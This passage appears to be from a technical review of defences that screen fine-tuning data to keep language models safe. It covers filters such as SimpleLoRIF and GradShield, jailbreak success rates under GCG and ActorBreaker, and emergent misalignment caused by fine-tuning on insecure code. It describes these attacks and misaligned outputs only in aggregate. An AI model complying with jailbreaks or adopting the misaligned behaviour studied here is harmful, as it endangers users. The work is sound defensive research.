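| Llama 1B, GCG | 38.0 ± 1.5% | 40.0 ± 0.6% | 39.0 ± 1.6% | 35.3 ± 2.0% | 30.3 ± 0.3% |
| Olmo 1B, GCG | 48.3 ± 0.3% | 48.0 ± 1.0% | 46.3 ± 2.3% | 49.0 ± 1.2% | 41.3 ± 2.4% |
| Llama 8B, GCG | 11.7 ± 0.3% | 9.7 ± 0.7% | 8.7 ± 0.7% | 9.3 ± 0.7% | 7.0 ± 0.6% |
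| Qwen 1.7B, ActorBreaker | 43.0 ± 4.4% | 41.7 ± 2.7% | 39.7 ± 0.9% | 42.0 ± 2.6% | 36.3 ± 1.2% |
| Llama 1B, ActorBreaker | 42.7 ± 0.7% | 43.3 ± 2.0% | 41.7 ± 0.3% | 43.3 ± 1.5% | 39.7 ± 0.3% |
| Olmo 1B, ActorBreaker | 47.0 ± 1.2% | 46.0 ± 0.6% | 45.7 ± 0.3% | 46.7 ± 0.7% | 43.3 ± 1.2% |
| Llama 8B, ActorBreaker | 41.7 ± 1.5% | 43.7 ± 1.2% | 43.3 ± 1.5% | 41.3 ± 0.9% | 37.7 ± 2.3% |

The headline reduction of up to 22% in ASR under GCG with SafeTulu is relative. On Qwen, ASR fell from 47.7% to 37.0%, or 10.7 percentage points. It fell by 7.7 points on the small Llama and by 7.0 on Olmo. Removing examples at random did not noticeably help any of these three models, so the smaller amount of data does not explain the gains.

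For Llama 3.1 8B, the relative reduction was larger, at 40%, but that is only about five requests in 100. Random removal also lowered this model's ASR, from 11.7% to 9.7%, so the ranking may account for less than three points of the drop.

The gains against ActorBreaker were smaller, between 3.0 and 6.7 points. SafeTulu had the lowest ASR on all four models, but on Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B its lead over the full dataset was only about 1.5 standard errors. The attack still succeeded on 36% to 43% of the requests.

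SafeTulu models were not much more likely to refuse harmless requests than models trained on the full data. On ORBench, which tests this with harmless requests that sound dangerous, their refusal rates were between 3.8 points lower and 1.6 points higher. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and medical questions mostly changed by a point or two. Qwen scored 9 points higher on following instructions, but removing examples at random raised its score almost as much. The three Qwen runs on the full data varied a great deal, so one poor run probably lowered the average used for comparison.

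All six researchers list DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, as an affiliation, so they have a commercial interest in showing that filtering works. They have released SafeTulu, so others can repeat the training.

### The language-model judge was a weak competitor

The judge, Qwen 3 8B, rated each example from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). With only six possible ratings for a million examples, many tied, so Reddy and colleagues broke ties at random. Random tie-breaking probably decided most of the judge's removals. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples in each of seven parts of Tulu 3, covering mathematics, coding, science and tables. Such uniform rates would result if nearly all these examples had the same rating and the ones to remove were picked at random.

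If so, the judge's ratings determined the removal of only about 5% of the dataset, and chance chose the other 15%. Reddy and colleagues also varied the share of data they removed, which helps to check this. These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B under GCG:

| Share removed | Judge | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 ± 1.5% | 38.0 ± 1.5% |
| 5% | 36.3 ± 1.9% | 35.0 ± 1.5% |
| 10% | 35.0 ± 1.5% | 33.7 ± 1.2% |
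| 20% | 39.0 ± 1.6% | 30.3 ± 0.3% |
| 40% | 43.0 ± 2.5% | 39.0 ± 0.6% |

At 5% and 10%, the two filters differ by 1.3 points, which is within the error. SimpleLoRIF's advantage appears at 20%, when the judge has probably run out of examples it rates as unsafe. Comparing each filter at its best setting reduces the gap from 8.7 points to 4.7. A judge with a finer scale, or one told to look for examples that encourage compliance, would be a harder test for SimpleLoRIF.

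### Why removing more data undid the benefit

SimpleLoRIF no longer helped when it removed 40% of the data. Reddy and colleagues infer that a filter eventually runs out of damaging examples and starts removing ones that support safety.

The examples in the removed fifth fit this explanation. Tulu 3 includes two sets of safety examples, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, and SimpleLoRIF removed 39% and 41% of them respectively, twice the average rate. One of the removed examples is a one-sentence refusal of a request about illegal pornography. Without safe references, the score may flag an example for its harmful topic even when the answer is a refusal. A larger cut would probably remove more of the refusals. Adding safe references might protect them, but the two-sided score did worse overall in these tests.

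Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, also found evidence that refusal depends on identifiable examples. They tried to weaken seven behaviours of a model based on OLMo 3 7B by removing 10% or 25% of a 25,000-example training set. For most behaviours, targeted removal worked no better than random removal, whether they chose the examples with gradients, hidden states or a judge. Refusal was the clear exception. Removing the examples that taught it made the model refuse less, and adding such examples to a coding-only dataset restored refusal. A safety filter that removes refusals by mistake could therefore seriously weaken a model's tendency to refuse.

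Much of what SimpleLoRIF removed had no obvious connection to safety. In NuminaMath, a set of mathematics solutions that include Python code, it was 1.7 times as likely to remove examples with error messages as the average example. The filter also tended to remove simple requests to write a Python function and arithmetic word problems, and to keep algebra and calculus. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce immediate compliance, but they stress that these are correlations. They did not remove one type of example at a time to measure its effect.

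### Scoring time compared with training time

Scoring with the 0.6-billion-weight proxy takes about 1.6 billion operations per token, at 2.6 operations per weight. Training takes 6 operations per weight for each token, which is 6 billion for a 1-billion-weight model and 48 billion for an 8-billion-weight one. By this count, scoring takes 26% as much arithmetic as one training epoch for the smaller model and 3% as much for the larger.

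Measured times give higher shares. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that two epochs on an 8-billion-weight model took 6 hours on 32 GPUs. One epoch therefore took 96 GPU-hours, compared with 8.1 for SimpleLoRIF's scoring. The 70-billion-weight model took 50 hours on 64 GPUs, also for two epochs. Scaling the 8B time down in proportion to the number of weights gives a rough estimate for a 1B model:

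| Target model | GPU-hours per training epoch | Scoring, by arithmetic | Scoring, by GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | about 12 (estimate) | 26% | 68% |
| 8B | 96 | 3% | 8% |
| 70B | 1,600 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The measured share for the 8B model is more than twice the share calculated by arithmetic, probably because small models use a GPU less efficiently. The same inefficiency would lengthen training for a 1B model, so its true share probably lies between a quarter and two thirds of an epoch. Reddy and colleagues also reduce the compute per model by using one set of scores for all four models.

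Removing a fifth of the data also shortens training. With two epochs on an 8B model, it saves about 38 GPU-hours, more than four times what the scoring takes, so screening need not increase total compute. Removing the same amount of data at random would save just as much training time. For a 1B model, the saving would be about 5 GPU-hours, less than the scoring takes.

More elaborate scores take much longer to compute. Rosser and Lee needed about 16 GPU-hours on H200s to compute influence scores that account for curvature for 25,000 examples on a 7-billion-parameter model. That is about 2.3 seconds of GPU time per example, 74 times as much as SimpleLoRIF needed with a much smaller model.

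Testing the result can also take more computation than the screen. Reddy and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps on each request and tried 512 strings per step, or 25.6 million trials for 100 requests. If each trial processes 50 tokens, attacking one model takes about 70% as much computation as their training run, which covered up to 602 million tokens. A developer who already runs such tests needs no extra computation, but one who wants to compare removing different fractions of the data has to train and test a model for each.

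### GradShield: scoring with the target model

Hu and colleagues designed GradShield for companies that fine-tune models on data from customers. The company first fine-tunes the model on all the data and tests its safety. If the model passes, the company releases it without scoring anything. If it fails, the procedure continues:

1. The original target model computes a FIHS score for every example.
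2. An algorithm chooses a cut-off from the distribution of scores. If two bell curves fit the scores much better than one, it cuts between them. Otherwise it removes examples more than two standard deviations above the mean, which is about 2% of the data if the scores are normally distributed.
3. The company fine-tunes the original model again on the remaining examples, then tests safety and task performance.
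4. If the model is still unsafe, the algorithm removes more examples. If task performance is too low, it puts some back. After a set number of failed attempts, the company rejects the job.

In a test with batches of four examples, scoring took about as long as one epoch of fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues therefore put the overhead at 25% for a four-epoch job, but this excludes the time spent fine-tuning again after scoring. With the first run, the scoring and a second run on slightly less data, the job takes almost as long as nine epochs instead of four. Each further attempt adds nearly four more. Scoring before the first run would keep the overhead near 25%, but the company would then have to score clean datasets too.

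Based on the training time reported in *Tulu 3*, scoring a million examples this way on an 8B model would take about 96 GPU-hours, 12 times as long as SimpleLoRIF took with its proxy. Hu and colleagues used far smaller datasets, mostly 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones, and fine-tuned with LoRA. They measured ASR on 100 harmful requests without a jailbreak attack, and counted any answer that lacked a standard refusal phrase as a success.

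The GradShield paper summarises the attack success rate (ASR) after filtering as consistently below 6%. In the main tests, ASR ranged from 0% to 6%, compared with 16% to 99% without a filter, while task performance fell by at most three points. Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, did nearly as well on one set of openly harmful examples, with an ASR of 7%. On identity-shift examples, its ASR was 53%, compared with 1% for GradShield.

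GradShield needed more than one attempt when harmful examples made up half or more of the data:

| Harmful share of data | No filter | One attempt | Two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | not needed |
| 30% | 98% | 2% | not needed |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% |
| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% |

These figures are much lower than SafeTulu's, but the tasks were different. GradShield removed deliberately added harmful examples from small datasets, and its tests used plain requests. SimpleLoRIF searched a large, mostly clean dataset for damaging examples, and its tests used attacks designed to overcome refusals.

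### Filters that need only forward passes

Li, Li and colleagues timed LARF, their filter based on middle-layer hidden states, on Alpaca with Llama 3.1. It took half an hour on one A100, while computing the gradients for He and colleagues' score took three hours on four A100s, or 24 times the GPU time. *DataShield* (2026), which introduces another hidden-state filter, reports a similar gap for 10,000 Alpaca examples on one L40 GPU: 0.17 hours for LARF, 0.5 for DataShield and 3.5 for He and colleagues' score. Both hidden-state filters also led to a lower ASR on Alpaca than He and colleagues' score for all three models in the study. The study did not include SimpleLoRIF.

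A small proxy model can cancel this compute advantage. LARF needs to run an 8-billion-weight Llama only as far as the 13th of its 32 layers, which takes about 6.5 billion operations per token. Computing SimpleLoRIF's gradients on a 0.6-billion-weight model takes about 1.6 billion operations per token.

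## How closely do cheap rankings match full scoring on the target model?

No published safety study appears to compare a lower-compute ranking with full scoring on the same target model. The nearest evidence is mixed. Small and large models largely agree on which datasets are best for training, and small models can find openly harmful examples about as well as large ones. But when dangerous and safe examples look alike, changing the scoring model can reverse the ranking.

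### What counts as agreement

The Spearman correlation compares two complete rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between example $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of examples, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A filter uses only the top of the ranking, so a high overall correlation can hide the errors that matter. Suppose full scoring ranks ten examples from A, the most dangerous, to J, and a developer removes the top two:

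| Ranking | Order | Spearman correlation with full scoring | Correct removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scoring | A B C D E F G H I J | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| First cheap score | C D A B E F G H I J | 0.90 | 0 of 2 |
| Second cheap score | A B J I H G F E D C | −0.02 | 2 of 2 |

The first low-compute score moves four examples by two places each, so the squared rank differences add up to only 16. Yet it removes C and D and keeps the two most dangerous examples. The second reverses the order of everything after B, which lowers the correlation to about zero, but it removes exactly the right examples.

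Measuring the overlap of the removed sets avoids this problem, but the result depends on how much the filter removes. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.9, the rankings share about 75% of their top fifth but only 54% of their top hundredth. Unrelated rankings would share 20% and 1%.

AUC compares a ranking with known labels, not with full scoring. Two rankings can have the same AUC and still flag different examples. AUC can also look too good when harmful examples are rare. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones, and the harmful ones take places 501 to 600. The AUC is 0.95, although the top 100 contains no harmful examples. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) shows the problem better because it is only 0.09, compared with about 0.01 for a random ranking. AUPRC is roughly the average precision across the places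 where harmful examples appear, where precision is the share of examples ranked at or above a given place that are harmful.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) and the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining compare a ranking with the actual effects of training, so they can also test full scoring, which is itself an approximation. Both require a lot of computation. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, notes that even approximate leave-one-out tests such as LDS need hundreds of training runs, and considers them infeasible for larger models. Li and colleagues measured LDS only on GPT-2-small.

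### Direct measurements of rank agreement

*Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, which introduced IProX, reports only one direct comparison of rankings, on a four-layer network trained on synthetic data. The Spearman correlation with the original influence scores stayed markedly higher under IProX's reweighted compression than under standard SVD, while the loss was about equally stable under both.

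For language models, the paper reports the benchmark scores of models trained on the selected data, which are only indirect evidence of agreement with full scoring. It notes that errors can build up across the layers of a deep network and cause "modest deviations in per example scores or selection rankings", but it does not measure them.

The benchmark scores give a hint about their size. If a proxy and the target chose the same examples, the resulting models would differ only by training noise. These are the average scores of Llama 3.2 3B on three benchmarks:

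| Share of data selected | Chosen with the target | Chosen with the 2.5B proxy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45.88 | 47.21 | +1.33 |
| 5% | 49.05 | 48.97 | −0.08 |
| 20% | 47.88 | 47.34 | −0.54 |

The gap is largest for the smallest selection, perhaps because two imperfectly correlated rankings would share the fewest examples there. With so few runs, it could also be noise.

In another direct measurement, ZOIF's forward-pass rankings had low overlap with ordinary gradient rankings, but ZOIF, like IProX, selects data for skills rather than safety.

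### Small and large models agree more about datasets than about examples

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models with 40 million to 760 million weights on ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four assembled by selection algorithms. For each of six test sets, they checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss also gave the largest model a low loss.

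The losses of a model with 57 million weights correlated strongly with those of the largest model, although training it took 175 times less compute. The smallest model took 370 times less, and its losses correlated strongly on four test sets but less strongly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests. On two multiple-choice tests, small models did no better than random guessing, but their losses still predicted those of the large model, so a proxy doesn't have to be good at a task to show which data helps with it.

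Screening requires finer distinctions, because it ranks individual examples within one dataset. When Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to select pretraining data for their largest model, the gain over random selection began to shrink once the small model's training compute fell to a quarter of the large model's. The two experiments use different measures, but the contrast between a factor of 4 here and a factor of 175 for whole datasets suggests that proxies are more reliable for comparing datasets than for choosing examples.

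A third experiment used image classifiers. Khaddaj and colleagues computed attribution scores with small networks and tested how well they predicted the outputs of the largest network. On ImageNet, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs (LDS) fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with networks 1,000 times smaller. The small networks' scores were therefore nearly as useful for prediction as the largest network's, but the two sets of scores may still have differed. Predictions with LDS values of 0.21 and 0.19 could correlate with each other at anything from −0.92 to 1. Khaddaj and colleagues did see considerable overlap between the images that small and large networks ranked highest and lowest, but they judged this by eye.

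Nayak and colleagues also found that models with as few as 135 million weights could select useful fine-tuning data for larger models. This result is also about the data's usefulness for skills such as mathematics and coding.

### Finding known harmful examples

Jiao and colleagues included a safety task in their benchmark. They mixed fewer than 100 harmful examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations, fine-tuned three models on the mixture and ranked the data by similarity to 10 to 30 other harmful examples. In a harder version, they added 66 to 121 examples in which a model refuses a harmful request. The table gives the AUPRC averaged over three sources of harmful data:

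| Scoring method | Ordinary data only | Refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| LESS, Pythia-1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| LESS, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| LESS, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Hidden states, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

With LESS, both 1B models did better on average than the 8B model. On harmful examples from JailbreakBench, the 1B Llama scored a perfect 1.000 and the 8B model 0.767. But on examples from ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, the 1B Llama scored only 0.294 and the 8B model 0.499. The two models must therefore have ranked the data very differently. Model size may not be the only reason, since Jiao and colleagues also fine-tuned the 8B model with a smaller batch size.

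The added refusals hurt detection more than the change of model did. For the 8B model, they cut the AUPRC of LESS on JailbreakBench from 0.767 to 0.114. LESS used only harmful reference examples, so it probably ranked safe answers about harmful topics as if they were harmful. The two-sided score subtracts similarity to refusals and might avoid this mistake, but Jiao and colleagues did not test it.

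The choice of reference examples mattered even more. When Jiao and colleagues replaced the labelled harmful answers with harmful answers generated by Pythia-1B, the AUPRC of LESS on JailbreakBench fell from 1.000 to 0.002, below the score of about 0.007 expected from a random ranking. A proxy could therefore match the target's ranking perfectly and still be useless for screening if both use poor references.

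### Equal detection can lead to different safety

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a larger scale in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*. They hid 65 to 97 harmful examples among about 41,600 ordinary conversations and more than 100 refusals. They scored everything with Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using gradients projected to 8,192 numbers, but did not compare the results with scores from unprojected gradients. Their reference examples came from the harmful training data itself, which probably made detection easier.

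They then removed the 100 highest-scoring examples and retrained the models. For harmful data from XSTest-Response, a set of labelled answers to risky requests, the results with Llama-3-8B were:

| Filter | Harmful examples found | Share of top 100 that was harmful | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 86.4% | 57% | 50% |
| WildGuard | 89.4% | 59% | 15% |
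| Projected gradients | 86.4% | 57% | 5% |

Llama Guard and the gradient score found the same number of harmful examples, but only filtering with the gradient score made the retrained model safer. Pan and colleagues' explanation is that gradients identify the examples that affect the model most. If so, the few examples two filters disagree on can matter more than the many they agree on.

The test had only 20 requests, however, so the gap between WildGuard and the gradient score is two answers. Llama Guard and the gradient score differ by nine answers, but training noise could account for part of that. With Gemma-2-9B as both scorer and target, the gradient score also gave the lowest ASR, 15% compared with 20% for WildGuard.

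### Telling insecure code from secure code

Openly harmful examples are a fairly easy test, because a model can recognise them by their content. Reddy and colleagues tried a much harder test, using two sets of 6,000 programming examples that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. The sets look alike, but the code in one contains security flaws. Fine-tuning on the insecure set can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

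Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients reveal this connection. They asked two models already fine-tuned on insecure code, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and a Mistral model with 24 billion, a series of questions unrelated to coding. Claude reviewed the answers, and the clearly misaligned ones became the reference examples. SimpleLoRIF then scored all 12,000 programming examples by their average similarity to these references. The AUC is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one:

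| Source of the harmful answers | Scoring model | AUC before insecure-code fine-tuning | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.535 | 0.247 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.502 | 0.832 |

With 6,000 examples in each set, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.005, so the value of 0.247 is a real reversal of the ranking. If the scores of both sets form bell curves of equal width, a filter that removes the top-scoring fifth at this AUC would select badly, with only about 19% of the removed examples being insecure, compared with about 93% at an AUC of 0.865. The standard error covers only the choice of programming examples, so a different sample of harmful answers could still change these results.

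The first two rows are the most informative about proxies because they use the same candidates and references. After fine-tuning, Mistral strongly favoured insecure code and Qwen strongly favoured secure code. Their AUC values limit how similar the two models' rankings can be. In two groups of equal size, the correlation between an example's rank and its label is $\sqrt{3}\,(\text{AUC}-0.5)$, which gives 0.63 for Mistral and −0.44 for Qwen. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is therefore at most 0.42 and may be much lower.

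Reddy et al. do not explain the reversal. One possible cause is that the score had no safe references. He et al. also got a reversed ranking on Dolly when they used only harmful references, and adding safe ones corrected it. Mistral's harmful answers may share some feature with secure code, such as tone or format, that affects Qwen's gradients more than the harmful content does. Adding safe references that answer the same questions harmlessly, then rescoring the examples, would test this.

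### The model's state matters as much as its identity

Before fine-tuning on insecure code, neither model separated the two sets well. When Mistral used its own later answers as references, it ranked secure code slightly higher, with an AUC of 0.431. The Spearman correlation between its rankings before and after fine-tuning can be at most 0.69.

This is a serious limitation for screening, because screening takes place before fine-tuning. A proxy that perfectly reproduced the untuned target's ranking would also reproduce its errors. The high AUC after fine-tuning is more relevant to an audit, where a developer already has a misbehaving model and is looking for the data responsible.

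The poor results before fine-tuning may come partly from the scoring method. SimpleLoRIF uses only the last four blocks and compresses each layer's gradient to a single outer product. Reddy and colleagues did not compute full gradients for comparison, so it is unclear whether the untuned models lack the signal or SimpleLoRIF discards it.

They also scored the code with untuned Qwen2.5-Coder models of different sizes:

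| Weights | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.507 |
| 3B | 0.549 |
| 7B | 0.573 |
| 14B | 0.590 |
| 32B | 0.552 |

The AUC was close to chance for the smallest model and rose with size up to 14 billion weights. Reddy and colleagues suggest that gradient signals may sometimes be sharper in small or intermediate models than in the largest ones. Their evidence is a single drop in AUC between the two largest models, which may have a simpler cause. The score uses only the last four blocks, which are a sixth of the 24 blocks in the 0.5B model but a sixteenth of the 64 in the 32B model, so it omits more of the larger network.

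### Why did a 0.6B model work on Tulu 3?

These results seem to conflict with SafeTulu, where an untuned model with 0.6 billion weights was used to select the examples to remove from Tulu 3, and models from three families became harder to jailbreak. But a model of nearly the same size could not distinguish insecure code from secure code. Reddy and colleagues had even found in their mathematics test that shrinking the scoring model reduced quality too much.

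They attribute the difference to the kind of signal. The link between insecure code and harmful answers on unrelated subjects is indirect and probably depends on the particular model and its training. The signal used for SafeTulu would be more general and so would transfer more easily between models.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The same filtered dataset helped all four target models, including one with 8 billion weights. The 1B models in DATE-LM were also good at finding openly harmful examples. But if the signal is general, different scoring models should also rank the examples in Tulu 3 similarly. Reddy and colleagues could not check this because they used only one scoring model for SimpleLoRIF on that dataset.

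The filter may instead have worked by removing certain types of data. It removed 7.9% of NuminaMath, 17.3% of CodeAlpaca (coding tasks) and 31.9% of No Robots (general instructions with human-written answers). A small model can easily recognise such types, but this doesn't help with the insecure code, because the two sets look alike. Random removal is not a sufficient control, since it takes the same share from every type. A better control would randomly remove the same percentage of each type as the filter did. If models trained on the resulting dataset were as safe as those trained on SafeTulu, the ranking within each type would have contributed nothing.

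The references also differed. SafeTulu used 43,469 labelled unsafe answers from an existing dataset, while the insecure-code test used a small set of answers written by the misaligned models. Jiao and colleagues found that answers written by the model itself can be useless as references, but they report results only for Pythia-1B. Scoring the insecure code against the SafeTulu references would show how much of the difference is due to the references.

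A filter that removes a fifth of the data can also tolerate many ranking errors. Suppose 5% of the examples weaken safety and the score identifies them with an AUC of only 0.7. If scores are normally distributed, the filter would still remove about 44% of the damaging examples, compared with 20% for random removal. But a score at chance level would remove only about 20% too. So if the ranking itself made SafeTulu safer, the 0.6B model must have detected something in Tulu 3 that the 0.5B model could not detect in the code.

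### An experiment that would measure agreement

Existing safety studies do not fully compare cheap rankings with full scoring on the target model. He and colleagues used a 7B model to select data for fine-tuning a 13B model, but did not rank the data with the 13B model. Reddy and colleagues compared SimpleLoRIF with the two-sided score, but the methods differ in both their references and their approximations, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of the approximation. Hu and colleagues found a high correlation between scores from one harmful request and scores from several, but this concerns only the number of references.

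A direct test could start by fully scoring 10,000 ordinary instruction examples on a safety-tuned 7B model. At 500 tokens per example, this would take about 18 minutes on a processor that sustains 200 trillion operations per second, or a few hours if the program uses the hardware poorly. The developer would then score the same examples with one approximation at a time, such as a random projection, rank-one storage, adapter gradients, the last four blocks or a small proxy. The references and normalisation would stay the same, so that any disagreement came from the approximation.

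For each ranking that approximates full scoring, the developer would report the Spearman correlation with full scoring and the overlap of the top 1%, 5% and 20%. Full scoring also changes with the choice of references, so the baseline for these figures is the agreement between two full rankings that use different sets of references. If those two share only 70% of their top 20%, an approximate ranking that shares 65% with full scoring matches it almost as well as a second full ranking does.

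To test whether the disagreements matter for safety, the developer would next fine-tune one copy of the model on examples that only full scoring places in the top fifth, and another on the same number of examples that only the approximate score places there. If both copies end up with a similar ASR, the approximate ranking has only swapped some dangerous examples for others. If the first copy becomes much less safe than the second, the approximate ranking misses examples that a filter should remove. This comparison is more sensitive than fine-tuning on the two filtered datasets, which would be mostly identical.

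The comparison would need many repetitions because ASR varies widely between random seeds. A standard deviation of 15 points is typical of He and colleagues' results, and at that level each group would need about 18 runs for a 10-point difference to be twice its standard error. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples is quick, so most of the computation would go into testing the models.
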